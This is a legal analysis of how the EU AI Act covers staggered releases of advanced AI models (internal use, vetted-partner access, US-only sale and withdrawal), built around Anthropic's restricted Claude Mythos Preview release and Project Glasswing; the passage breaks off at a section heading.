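# Frontier AI regulation in the European Union and the staggered release of advanced models

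## The AI Act, the AI Office and the staged release of AI models

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Chapter V places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chat assistants, coding tools and many other products, with heavier duties for developers of the most capable ones. Most of these duties begin only when a developer places a model on the EU market. However, developers sometimes stagger the release of an advanced model, for example by using it in-house first, then giving it to a few partners, then selling it in some countries before others. A powerful model can therefore be in use for weeks or months before most of the Act's duties apply to it.

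On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, but did not release it to the general public. The model had apparently found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that the model might enable cyberattacks unless software makers could first test it against their own defences. Anthropic therefore formed Project Glasswing, which gave Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organisations access so that they could look for weaknesses in their own products. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety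 apparatus* described a core group of 12 American technology companies and a wider group of another 40 organisations.

The Decoder reported that European authorities had almost no insight into the model, while the United Kingdom was already running its own tests. ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* reported no known EU institution with working access through Glasswing, although the Bank of England, the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury had received briefings. ActuIA is a minor outlet and hedged its statement, but later reporting supports it. On 1 June, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) cited unnamed people saying that Anthropic was about to admit ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity. ENISA would be the first EU agency with access, almost eight weeks after the announcement.

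What Anthropic owed the EU during those weeks depends on how the Act defines a model, a provider and a market.

### Models and the products built on them

The Act sets separate duties for a model and for a product built on it. Its definitions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems or applications. The definition applies however the developer supplies the model, but it excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, which is an important exception for unreleased models.

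An AI system, by contrast, is the working product, which infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. If a developer rents out a language model and a software firm builds a recruitment tool on it, the developer is the provider of the model. The software firm is the provider of the tool, and the Act calls such a firm a downstream provider. A developer that sells its own chat assistant fills both roles.

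The duties for AI systems depend largely on how they are used. The Act bans some practices outright, sets detailed requirements for high-risk uses such as those in certain regulated products, and requires transparency in other cases. A general-purpose model has no single use to regulate, so the duties fall on its developer, whatever customers later build with it. The recitals (the legislators' stated reasons) in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* add that firms further down the chain need to understand a model they did not make, both to build on it and to meet their own obligations. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, inform downstream providers, follow a policy on EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

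The AI Act uses systemic risk to distinguish the most advanced models from the rest. A systemic risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", can spread at scale through products built on the models, and has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. Because this standard changes as the most advanced models improve, the legislators added a numerical threshold. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP).

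The Act's territorial reach also differs between models and systems. A provider of an AI system in a third country can fall under the Act merely because people in the EU use the system's output. A company can also bring a system under the Act by "putting into service", which includes supplying it for the company's own use in the Union. Neither route exists for models in the wording of Articles 2 and 3. The Act covers model providers, wherever established, that place a model on the EU market. This means first supplying the model for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free.

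### The institutions

National authorities supervise most AI systems, but only the European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, restates this division. The Commission can designate a model as one with systemic risk, must publish a list of these models, and can adjust the compute threshold as the technology changes.

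The AI Office, which carries out this supervision, is a function of the Commission rather than a separate agency, and any reference to it in the Act is a reference to the Commission. There is therefore no independent EU-level regulator for advanced models that could act against the Commission's wishes. The Omnibus added a promise of adequate resources for the Office, and its recitals call for enough permanent staff with in-depth technical expertise. Both passages are subject to the EU's budgetary procedure, so the number of engineers and evaluators will depend on budget negotiations.

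The scientific panel, a group of outside experts, advises the AI Office on which models belong in the systemic-risk class and helps it develop benchmarks and other evaluation methods. The Commission selects the panel's members for their current knowledge of AI. They must be independent of every provider of AI models or systems and publish a declaration of interests. The panel can also issue a qualified alert, a formal warning that a particular model may pose systemic risks, after which the Commission may designate it as a systemic-risk model. Article 68, which sets up the panel, does not give members the right to test models themselves, so an alert about an unreleased model would have to rest on what its developer or others had disclosed.

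The Member States take part through the European Artificial Intelligence Board (AI Board), in which each country has one representative. The Board advises the Commission on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models and gives opinions on the panel's alerts. The AI Office runs the Board's secretariat and attends its meetings without a vote.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has a less central role under the AI Act, even though hacking ability was the main worry about Mythos. The Act's governance chapter gives it a permanent seat on the advisory forum, a body of industry, civil society, academic and standards organisations that must meet at least twice a year and gives opinions when the Board or the Commission requests them. The seat carries no power to inspect a model, so the access that Anthropic was preparing for ENISA in June 2026 came through the company's own programme.

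### The timetable and the 2026 amendments

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's scope and definitions, and its first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus amendments enter into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining provisions, including the Commission's powers to enforce the duties on models |
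| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Requirements for the two groups of high-risk AI systems |

The law's duties for AI models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. A company that placed a new model on the EU market in the autumn of 2025, for example, had to meet them immediately. Project Glasswing began during that year, nearly four months before enforcement started. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), an article on the news site The Next Web, reports that the Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. The Commission can fine companies and evaluate their models, and it has issued an implementing regulation for the evaluations.

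Article 111(3) gives providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to make it comply with the Act. This extension does not cover models that entered the EU market later, including Mythos and the other new models of 2026.

The Omnibus did not change these dates. Its best-known effect is to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's overview, states that the new law neither suspends nor defers the obligations on general-purpose models, which matches the enacted text. The legislators also kept the rule that ties most duties to the EU market, the definitions of a general-purpose AI model and of placing on the market, and the exclusion for research and testing before release. Parliament adopted its position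 on 16 June 2026 and the Council decided on 29 June, both more than two months after the Mythos announcement. The stated purpose of the amendments was to simplify the Act, so it would be a mistake to read them as a considered verdict on staggered release.

A few of the amendments affect model developers. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by implementing act. It now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking the Board's opinion into account, and publishes the result. The European Union justified the change by citing the limited legal effect of such codes. Providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate, such as the Code of Practice of July 2025. Model developers may also now process sensitive personal data, but only where strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias.

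The larger change gives the AI Office authority over more products. The Office already supervised AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model. Its exclusive competence now extends to systems whose provider and model developer are separate companies in the same corporate group, and to systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. There are exceptions, including certain regulated products and systems used in the administration of justice. For systems within its remit, the Office can inspect business premises in the EU and order a company to give access to its system. It may also set up a regulatory sandbox, where developers test systems under supervision before release. The new inspection powers and the sandbox apply to AI systems, so they do not cover an unreleased model with no European product built on it.

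### Four release situations

How far the Act applies to a model depends on the model's relationship to the EU market, and the law is often unclear on this point. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), Christoph Winter, the commentary's general editor, says that many of the law's most consequential provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation. Four situations raise different questions, and a single model may pass through several of them.

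Internal deployment is the use of a model only within the company that developed it, for example in its own software, research or security work. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. That wording fits a model under test better than one that has spent months doing the company's routine work. The duty to notify the Commission about a model with systemic risk makes it harder still to say whether the Act covers internal deployment, because the legislators expected providers to know before training ended whether a model would cross the compute threshold.

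Under restricted release, the developer gives the model to selected, vetted partners, as Anthropic did in April 2026. The Act can still apply if access is free, because it also covers supply without payment. It is harder to determine whether giving the model to a few chosen firms counts as supplying it on the EU market. The answer may depend on where the firms are located and where they use the model. For example, an American partner might run it in the United States to find flaws in software that it sells across Europe.

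A developer may also sell a model to the general public only outside the EU. This is clearly commercial activity, but the model has not been supplied on the EU market. If a company outside the EU builds a system on the model and people in the EU use the system's output, the rules for systems may still apply to that company, even where it is doubtful that the rules for models apply to the original developer.

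When a provider withdraws a model it has already placed on the EU market, the duties have already applied, and it is unclear which of them continue. Article 3 defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. A provider can cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers, but copies of a model published for download may stay in use after the provider withdraws it. According to the recitals in Hannes Snellman's edition, compliance may be harder to secure after an open-source release.

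## When releasing a model brings it under the AI Act

A release brings a model under the Act when it meets a single legal test set out across Article 2, Article 3 and a recital. Article 2(1)(a), reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* page, applies the test to developers inside and outside the EU.

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as the person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark (Article 3(3)). Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as the first "making available" of a model on the Union market, and Article 3(10) sets the conditions for making available.

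A developer therefore places a model on the market the first time it supplies the model, or access to it, to somebody else on the Union market, for distribution or use, as part of a commercial activity. Supplying the same model to more customers does not place it on the market again. The definitions set no minimum number of customers. They also don't explain "Union market" or "commercial activity", and most of the difficult cases depend on the meaning of one of those phrases.

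The model must also be a general-purpose one under Article 3(63), which is rarely in doubt for advanced models. The Commission's indicative criterion is training compute above 10²³ FLOP and the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. This compute threshold is a hundredth of the one at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping, but only until they are placed on the market, so the exclusion doesn't help determine whether a particular release counts as placing on the market.

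Under Recital 97, a developer can place a model on the market through software libraries, direct downloads, physical copies or application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. A model also counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and makes that system available on the market or puts it into service. Otherwise, a company could sell a chatbot across Europe and argue that it had never placed the underlying model on the market.

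A developer that meets the test does not need a permit. Farrell (2026) points out in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that the Act requires an assessment before certain high-risk systems go on the market but has no equivalent requirement for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The developer therefore initially judges whether a release meets the test.

### How the Commission reads the test

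The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, explain how the Commission interprets these provisions. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that departs from them takes a legal risk.

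The guidelines list examples of placing a model on the market. A developer can do so through a software library, an API, a public download repository, a physical copy or a cloud computing service. Copying the model onto a customer's own infrastructure also counts, as does building it into a website chatbot or a mobile app in an app store. A final example covers some internal uses of a model, which the next section examines.

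The list shows that a developer cannot escape the Act by keeping the model on its own servers and selling access, or by offering only an app. Every example of outside supply repeats the condition that the model becomes available "on the Union market", but the list does not explain how to tell whether a particular customer is on that market.

On that question, the guidelines refer to the Blue Guide, the European Commission's 2022 handbook on EU product law. Under the Blue Guide, an online offer counts as making a product available in the EU if it targets end users there, which means that the seller directs its activities to a Member State by any means. Authorities must decide this case by case. Baker McKenzie's *Update of the content of the European Commission's Blue Guide* lists delivery to the EU, acceptance of payment from EU customers and the use of EU languages among the relevant factors.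 The law firm Noerr notes that the Blue Guide's "end user" can be a company or a consumer if it is resident or established in the Union.

The Blue Guide deals with toys, lifts, machinery and other physical goods, so it fits AI models imperfectly. It retains an older test for online sales based on "an ordering and shipping system", but a developer that sells access to a model ships nothing. Language is a weak indicator too, since English is an official EU language and most American services already use it. Payment, contracts and the location of customers are probably better evidence.

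Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, the main training run on a large body of data that gives the model its general abilities. Everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle and does not create a new model. The Commission adopted this broad view because developers continuously refine, compress and merge models, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

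Not every duty applies from the first day of training. The duty to keep documentation, for example, concerns models that a provider places on the market. But once a model is on the market, its provider must assess and reduce its systemic risks throughout the lifecycle, including during later development. Farrell argues that the Act applies from pre-training onwards if the developer plans to offer the model in the EU. The duty to notify the Commission supports his view, since it can arise before training is complete. But his argument depends on the developer's plans, which an outside authority may find hard to prove.

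The broad view of the lifecycle may also affect staggered release in a way the guidelines do not discuss. Suppose a company sells a model in the EU, then trains it further and offers the much stronger version only in the United States. On the Commission's reading, both versions are the same model, which is already on the EU market. The Commission could therefore argue that the company must also assess the risks of the stronger version. The company would reply that it has never supplied that version in Europe. The Commission's argument would not work if the stronger model came from a new pre-training run.

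### Developers that exclude the EU

A model can reach Europe inside another company's product even if its developer has no European customers. If the developer first supplies the model to a firm on the EU market, the European Commission considers the model placed on the market and the developer its provider. Its guidelines have a separate rule for models that a developer supplies outside the EU.

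Suppose an American developer sells API access to an American software firm, which builds a legal research tool and sells it in Germany. In the Commission's view, the model enters the EU market when the tool does. The developer is then the model's provider and must meet all of a provider's obligations, even though the developer itself sold nothing in Europe. The Commission says it wants every general-purpose model used in the Union to comply with the Act.

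The developer can avoid this result by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover the model's distribution and use on the Union market, including its integration into systems meant for that market. If the software firm sells its tool in Germany anyway, the Commission will treat that firm as the model's provider.

The software firm would then need technical documentation about training it did not carry out, a copyright policy, and a public summary of data it has probably never seen. If the model carried systemic risk, the firm would also have to evaluate the model and reduce that risk. The guidelines require much less of a company that modifies someone else's model. It normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and even then its documentation need cover only the modification. The guidelines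 have no similar limits for a firm that integrates an excluded model. Few firms could meet these duties without the developer's help, so a valid exclusion is likely to keep the model out of European products.

The legal basis for this rule is open to challenge. Under Article 3(3), a provider must develop a model or have it developed, and the software firm in the example did neither. The Commission's best argument is probably about purpose, since without the rule a developer could use a contract term to leave a model in use across Europe with nobody responsible for it.

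The guidelines also do not specify what form the exclusion must take. The obvious method is a term in the customer contract, but the Commission does not explain whether the developer must also block European traffic or check what its customers sell. A developer with such a term would have a weaker case if it knowingly served a customer's European product.

### Sale in the United States only

A developer that sells a model only to American customers does not supply it on the Union market, so Article 2(1)(a) clearly does not apply. The Blue Guide takes the same approach to goods: EU law does not stop a manufacturer from making products to another country's requirements if they will not enter the EU market.

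CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argued after the Mythos announcement that Europe did not need a new law because the existing law mostly covered the problem. It pointed out that the rules on systemic risk reach developers outside the EU. However, those rules apply only when the developers place a model on the European market, so they do not cover a model that its developer keeps in America.

CMS raised a harder case, in which someone uses a model that is blocked in the EU to break into European computers. The firm considers it unclear whether Article 2(1)(c), which covers the use of a system's output in the Union, would then bring the model under the Act. But that rule refers only to AI systems. Recital 97 does not bring the model under the Act either, because it requires the provider to make its own system available on the market or put it into service, and using output in Europe is neither.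 Article 2(1)(c) could subject a system's provider or deployer (an organisation or person that uses a system professionally) to the rules for systems, but it is a weak basis for demanding a risk assessment of the model.

A US-only sale is therefore outside the rules for models as long as the model itself stays out of Europe. Keeping it out requires the developer to control what its customers build, so the exclusion matters even to a company with no European sales. Publishing a model for download makes this much harder, because the guidelines count a public repository as a channel for placing a model on the market, and anyone in Europe can usually reach one.

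### Access for vetted partners outside the EU

Restricted release meets some parts of the test. The developer supplies the model to another organisation for use, which counts even if that organisation pays nothing. Under the Blue Guide, making available requires only an offer or agreement, written or verbal, according to the extracts in EDANA's *The Implementation of the General Product Safety Regulation* (2026), a guide from a trade body for the nonwovens industry. A partnership agreement meets that requirement. A company that gives its model to major customers and suppliers is probably also acting in the course of a commercial activity, even if its main aim is to improve security.

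PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns* relayed an Agence France-Presse report that all 40 companies to which Anthropic offered early access to Mythos were American. If they received and used the model only in the United States, Anthropic did not place it on the EU market, so the release did not meet that condition for the AI Act to apply.

The partners' nationality does not entirely settle whether the Act applies, because large American technology companies have subsidiaries, staff and data centres in Europe. If a partner's Irish subsidiary received its own access, Anthropic would be supplying a company established in the Union. If an engineer in Dublin used the American parent's account, the answer would be less clear, because the contract is American but Article 3(10) covers supply for "use on the Union market". A careful developer would address access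 from Europe in the partnership agreement.

A partner might also use the model to find a flaw in software that it sells in Europe. Under the guidelines, a model enters the market when a firm integrates it into an AI system, but the corrected software that European customers receive does not contain the model. This kind of defensive work, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing, therefore does not seem to place the model on the EU market. A partner would place it on the market by building it into a security product for European clients.

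CMS also suggests that Anthropic could rely on the Act's exclusion for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exclusion, in Article 2(8), does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but CMS thinks Project Glasswing probably did not amount to such testing. This is debatable, because partners that search their own commercial software for flaws are using the model for practical work, even if the developer also learns from it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads Article 2(8) as covering only the period before any deployment, internal or external, which would leave partner access outside the exclusion. The disagreement matters in practice only once a partner in the EU joins, because a developer that has not placed a model on the EU market does not need the exclusion.

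### Access for one European company or an EU agency

Supplying a model to one European customer is probably enough to bring it under the Act. Article 3(9) refers to the first supply, and the Act does not require general sale. The guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market include copying it onto "a customer's own infrastructure", in the singular, and supplying it to a single downstream firm on the Union market. A developer that gave one bank in Frankfurt access for its routine security work would have difficulty arguing that the Act did not apply, and could not rely on the access being free, confidential or limited to vetted users.

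A customer's location can matter more than the number of customers. PYMNTS reported in April 2026 that Anthropic was ready to offer Mythos to British banks. A developer can give a bank in London access to a model without placing it on the Union market, because the United Kingdom has left the EU. Giving the same access to an EU subsidiary of that bank would raise the question of whether the developer had done so.

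The developer's best argument would be that the European company was only testing the model. This would be more convincing if the trial was short, and the company reported its results and did not rely on the model in its business. The Act sets no time limit or other criterion for when a trial becomes ordinary use.

Access for an EU agency is harder to classify. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (10 September 2026) shows that the question is practical. The Act does not treat public bodies as a special case here. Its definition of a deployer includes public authorities and agencies, and the requirement of commercial activity applies to the supplier. A developer that sold an EU agency an ordinary subscription would therefore place the model on the market in the usual way.

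Giving public officials access to a model only so they can examine it resembles cooperation with an authority more than supply to a customer. In its guidelines, the European Commission encourages providers to cooperate informally with the AI Office while they are still training their models, which would make little sense if such cooperation could place a model on the market. But the text contains no exemption for access by public bodies. If an agency went beyond evaluation and used the model to search EU networks for weaknesses, it would be using the model much as a private partner does. The Commission has little reason to argue that such use places the model on the market, since developers would be less willing to give European bodies early access if doing so triggered the full set of duties.

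### European users of a US-only service

People in Europe sometimes use services that are not offered there, for example by hiding their location with a VPN or using an American colleague's account. Articles 3(9) and 3(10) concern what the provider supplies on the Union market and do not mention such users. This suggests that a customer cannot place a model on the market by evading the provider's restrictions.

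The Blue Guide's targeting test leads to the same result. If a developer blocks European internet addresses, refuses European payment cards and excludes EU residents in its terms, it is hard to argue that the developer directs its service to a Member State. A restriction that the developer states but does not enforce gives much less protection. A developer that accepts European cards, bills customers at European addresses and advertises in Germany is targeting the EU, even if it describes the service as American on its website.

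Many services fall between these cases. A company might advertise only at home but leave its website open to everyone, then find that a tenth of its subscribers live in Europe. The Blue Guide calls for assessing each case individually and sets no number of users at which accepting Europeans counts as targeting them. Continuing to charge these subscribers after learning where they live would count against the company.

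European businesses that get around an exclusion also run a risk, because the guidelines' rule on excluded models covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. If a German manufacturer obtains an excluded model through its American subsidiary and builds an internal tool on it for its staff in Germany, the manufacturer could become the provider of the model under the guidelines, even though it sells no AI product. The rule would not apply to an employee who only asks a chatbot a question, because doing so does not integrate a model into a system.

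### Withdrawal after release

*Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Anthropic halted access to two newer models in June 2026. Such a withdrawal does not undo an earlier placing on the market. Because Article 3(9) refers to the first making available, a model already supplied in the EU has permanently met the test, and its developer remains answerable for the period when it was available.

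The Act is less clear about the duties that continue afterwards. Under ordinary product law, the relevant rules largely stop applying to a product once it reaches its end user, apart from measures such as recalls. The duties on models last longer. The European Commission expects providers to keep documentation up to date and to assess systemic risks throughout the lifecycle, which covers development, availability and use. If a developer withdraws a model from Europe but keeps selling it in America, the lifecycle continues, and the Commission could argue that the duties do too. The developer would answer that the Act regulates models on the Union market, which this model has left.

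The Commission's argument is stronger for records and past conduct than for new risk assessments. If withdrawal ended every duty at once, a provider could avoid answering questions about a serious incident by switching off European access. But an annual assessment of risks to the EU would probably achieve little for a model that nobody there can use.

A developer that restores European access to a model after an interruption probably does not place it on the market again, but resumes supplying a model that was already subject to the Act. Slides on the Blue Guide from the European Commission (2024) state that each individual product can be placed on the Union market only once. For physical goods this means each item, so every phone has its own date of placement. A model on a server has no separate items, and the guidelines treat all its versions as one model. If the model was first released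 in the EU before 2 August 2025, the extended deadline of August 2027 should still apply after the interruption, because the guidelines apply that deadline to the whole lifecycle.

### What the Act requires and what the Code adds

The Commission appeared to take a wider view of its remit in April 2026. CNA's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* reported remarks by the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier on 17 April, when Anthropic's cybersecurity models were not yet available in the EU. Regnier noted that Anthropic had committed to the Code of Practice and said that "in this framework" the company was obliged to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe".

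In his opening words, Regnier attributed the obligation to the Code. He did not claim that the Act itself covered a model that was unavailable in Europe, which would have been difficult to reconcile with Article 2(1)(a). The Code is voluntary, and providers use it to show that they meet duties the Act already places on them. Anthropic made a commitment by signing the Code, but doing so did not place Mythos on the EU market.

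His remark can mean two things. On a broad reading, a signatory must assess the risks of every advanced model it builds, including any it never intends to sell in Europe. On a narrower reading, the signatory must begin its assessment during development, when it may not yet have decided where to offer the model. The narrower reading fits the Act better and matches CMS's description of the Code, under which a signatory must complete its assessment and find the risks acceptable before it places a model on the EU market. That obligation sets no clear deadline for a model that never enters the EU market.

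Breaking the Act and breaking the Code also have different consequences. A provider that places a model on the EU market and fails to assess its systemic risks breaks the Act and, since August 2026, can be fined. The guidelines describe no separate penalty for breaking the Code. They treat following the Code as evidence of compliance with the Act. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine because of commitments they have carried out. If the Act does not apply to a model, the Commission can remind the signatory of its promise, but it has no obvious basis for a fine.

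In April 2026 the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules. The European Commission's *General FAQ* page had also promised that, for the first year, the AI Office would presume good faith if a signatory did not carry out all its commitments immediately. Regnier's statement therefore described an expectation that the Commission could raise in its talks with Anthropic but could not yet enforce.

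A company that has not signed the Code must show by other means that it complies with the Act. If it has duties under Chapter V, the guidelines warn that it may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. A developer that has neither signed the Code nor supplied a model in Europe, and has no plans to do so, has made no commitment of the kind Regnier described.

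## Models used only inside the company that built them

The first people to use an advanced model are usually the staff of the company that built it. OpenAI's employees had access to GPT-4 for six months before its public release in March 2023, according to its system card, a developer's description of a model's abilities and tests. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a chapter of a legal commentary, cites this example and several newer ones. In the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported deploying several versions for internal use and evaluation late in training, with broader use over time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in May 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

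A company can use that lead to work on its next model. Google DeepMind says its coding agent AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models, has made the company's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models AlphaEvolve uses. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes autonomous AI research as one of the most consequential uses of an internal model. The main worry is that models that help design their successors could increase capabilities faster than people can check the results. Customers and independent researchers cannot examine a model at this stage, and regulators often cannot either.

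Unlike California's law on advanced models, the AI Act does not expressly mention internal use. Pistillo says it is an open question whether the Act applies to internal deployment, although on his own reading it would cover most internal deployment that has a link to the EU.

### Bare models and working systems

Much of the dispute depends on the difference between a model and a system. A system can come under the Act when a company puts it into service for its own use in the Union, but the Act has no equivalent provision for models.

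A model is a set of trained numbers that does nothing until software runs it. Staff need at least a window for typing questions, and an agent that writes code or runs experiments also needs tools, computing power and permission to change files. Adding these components makes the model part of a system. The European Commission likewise says on its AI Act help pages that an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface.

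Almost every serious internal use therefore involves a system. A model that is still being trained, or that the company has stored without using, is not part of one.

Classifying an in-house agent as a system does little by itself to help the AI Office regulate it, because a coding agent is unlikely to count as high-risk and the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk falls on the provider of the model. It matters more to a regulator whether putting the agent into service also brings its underlying model under Chapter V.

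### The case for coverage

Recital 97 treats a provider's own model as placed on the market once the provider puts a system containing it into service. Pistillo considers this the most persuasive basis for covering internal models.

Suppose a Californian developer builds a coding agent on an unreleased model and gives it to its engineers in Dublin. The Act's definition of an AI system does not distinguish between employees and customers, so the agent qualifies as one. The developer has put the agent into service because it supplied the agent for its own use in the Union and for an intended purpose, which is the work it meant the engineers to do. Under recital 97, the developer has also placed the underlying model on the market, so the duties for models apply alongside any duties for systems.

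Pistillo identifies two other routes by which the Act could cover systems. It applies to deployers located in the Union, which could include the developer's European staff. It also applies to providers and deployers elsewhere if their system's output is used in the Union. In his example, a foreign company runs a research agent abroad and shares the findings with European colleagues, who use them in their own work. Large developers probably share results between offices routinely, so the second route could cover a lot of internal research. But, as with a model sold only in the United States, using the output in Europe triggers only the rules for systems.

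Another argument applies to the model itself, without relying on a system. The Blue Guide describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and an EU regulation on products linked to deforestation counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. A company that gives its staff a model for their work might therefore be making it available "in the course of a commercial activity". The Commission's guidelines lend this reading some support, because their examples of placing a model on the market include a model "used for internal processes". Pistillo doubts this reading because it stretches the ordinary meaning of placing something on a market and leaves little difference between that phrase and putting into service.

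Pistillo also points out that if the Act excluded internal general-purpose models and the systems that contain them, it would oddly still cover in-house tools built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones. He accepts that the legislators may have intended something like this, since other commentators describe the duties on general-purpose models as a "light" version of those on systems.

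The case for coverage is weakest in its reliance on recital 97. In *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989), the Court of Justice held that a recital can help interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. Article 3(9), which defines placing on the market, does not mention building a model into the provider's own system. Pistillo himself argues, about a recital that seems to widen the exemption for scientific research (recital 109), that a recital cannot depart from the article it accompanies. A developer could make the same argument against recital 97. The best reply is that recital 97 clarifies an unclear phrase, whereas recital 109 conflicts with the wording of an article. A court might accept that, or it might decide that treating in-house use as supply on a market changes the definition.

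The other difficulty is location. If the Californian developer gives the agent only to its staff in California, it has not supplied the agent for its own use in the Union, so the AI Office cannot rely on recital 97. A developer could avoid the Act on this point by blocking access from its European offices. Pistillo notes that the meaning of "in the Union" is still unclear. For example, an agent that runs in a Swedish data centre on instructions from San Francisco might or might not count as being used in the Union.

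### The case against coverage

A developer's simplest argument that the AI Act does not cover an internal model is the wording of Article 2(1)(a), which mentions "putting into service" for systems but not for models. A court could take the omission as deliberate. Article 3(63) supports this reading because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. These provisions make a strong case for excluding a model on its own, but they are less convincing for a model inside a working agent, since recital 97 expressly describes a model that reaches the market through its provider's own system.

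Developers can also rely on two exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company has developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts the work of researching, testing and developing a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service.

#### Scientific research

A company that uses an internal model to automate AI research might claim the exemption in Article 2(6). Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly, as covering only models developed specifically for scientific research and intended for no other purpose. A general-purpose model that also drafts contracts for the legal department, or that the company intends to sell, would not qualify. Recital 25 supports this reading because it keeps any other system used for research and development subject to the Act.

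The same recital contrasts scientific research with product-oriented research, but the Act defines neither. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research develops a product or substance further, for example by scaling up production in a pilot plant.

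By this standard, training an AI model with a deliberate flaw to study how the flaw behaves would be scientific research. Reverse engineering a model's internal computations would usually qualify too. Improving the training process for the next commercial model, or using the company's chips more efficiently, would be product-oriented.

The comparison with chemicals is the weakest part of this analysis. A one-tonne limit has no obvious equivalent in computing, and Pistillo acknowledges that some plainly scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous. A developer could instead cite the EU's data protection law, which counts technological development, applied research and privately funded research as scientific. Basic research can also end up in a product years later. But even under a generous definition of "scientific", the sole-purpose requirement would still apply, and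 few of a commercial developer's main models could meet it.

It is unresolved whether Article 2(6) exempts a system that a company builds solely for scientific research around a general-purpose model it also uses for other things. Because the article refers to "AI systems or AI models", Pistillo suggests that the system might be exempt even if the model is not.

#### Testing before deployment

Pistillo reads the exemption in Article 2(8) as ending at the first deployment, whether internal or external. A developer that checks an unfinished model for dangerous abilities is still testing it, but once employees rely on the model to write the company's software, the developer has put a system into service. Recital 25 confirms that the Act can apply to the result of earlier research.

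The difficult cases combine internal use with evaluation. Anthropic, for example, described its early versions of Opus 4.6 as being in "provisional internal use and evaluation". An engineer who fixes a real bug with such a version is doing ordinary work and also showing the company how well the model performs. The Act has no rule for separating the two. It is also unclear which stages of development the exemption covers, since planning, the main training run and later refinement could all qualify.

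Even so, a developer would struggle to defend the claim that months of routine work are only a test. Developers also learn from paying customers, so if learning something were enough to count as testing, the testing phase would never end. The case for the exemption is much stronger for a short trial with set tasks, a small group of users and a decision at the end about whether to deploy the model.

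### Internal processes and systemic risk

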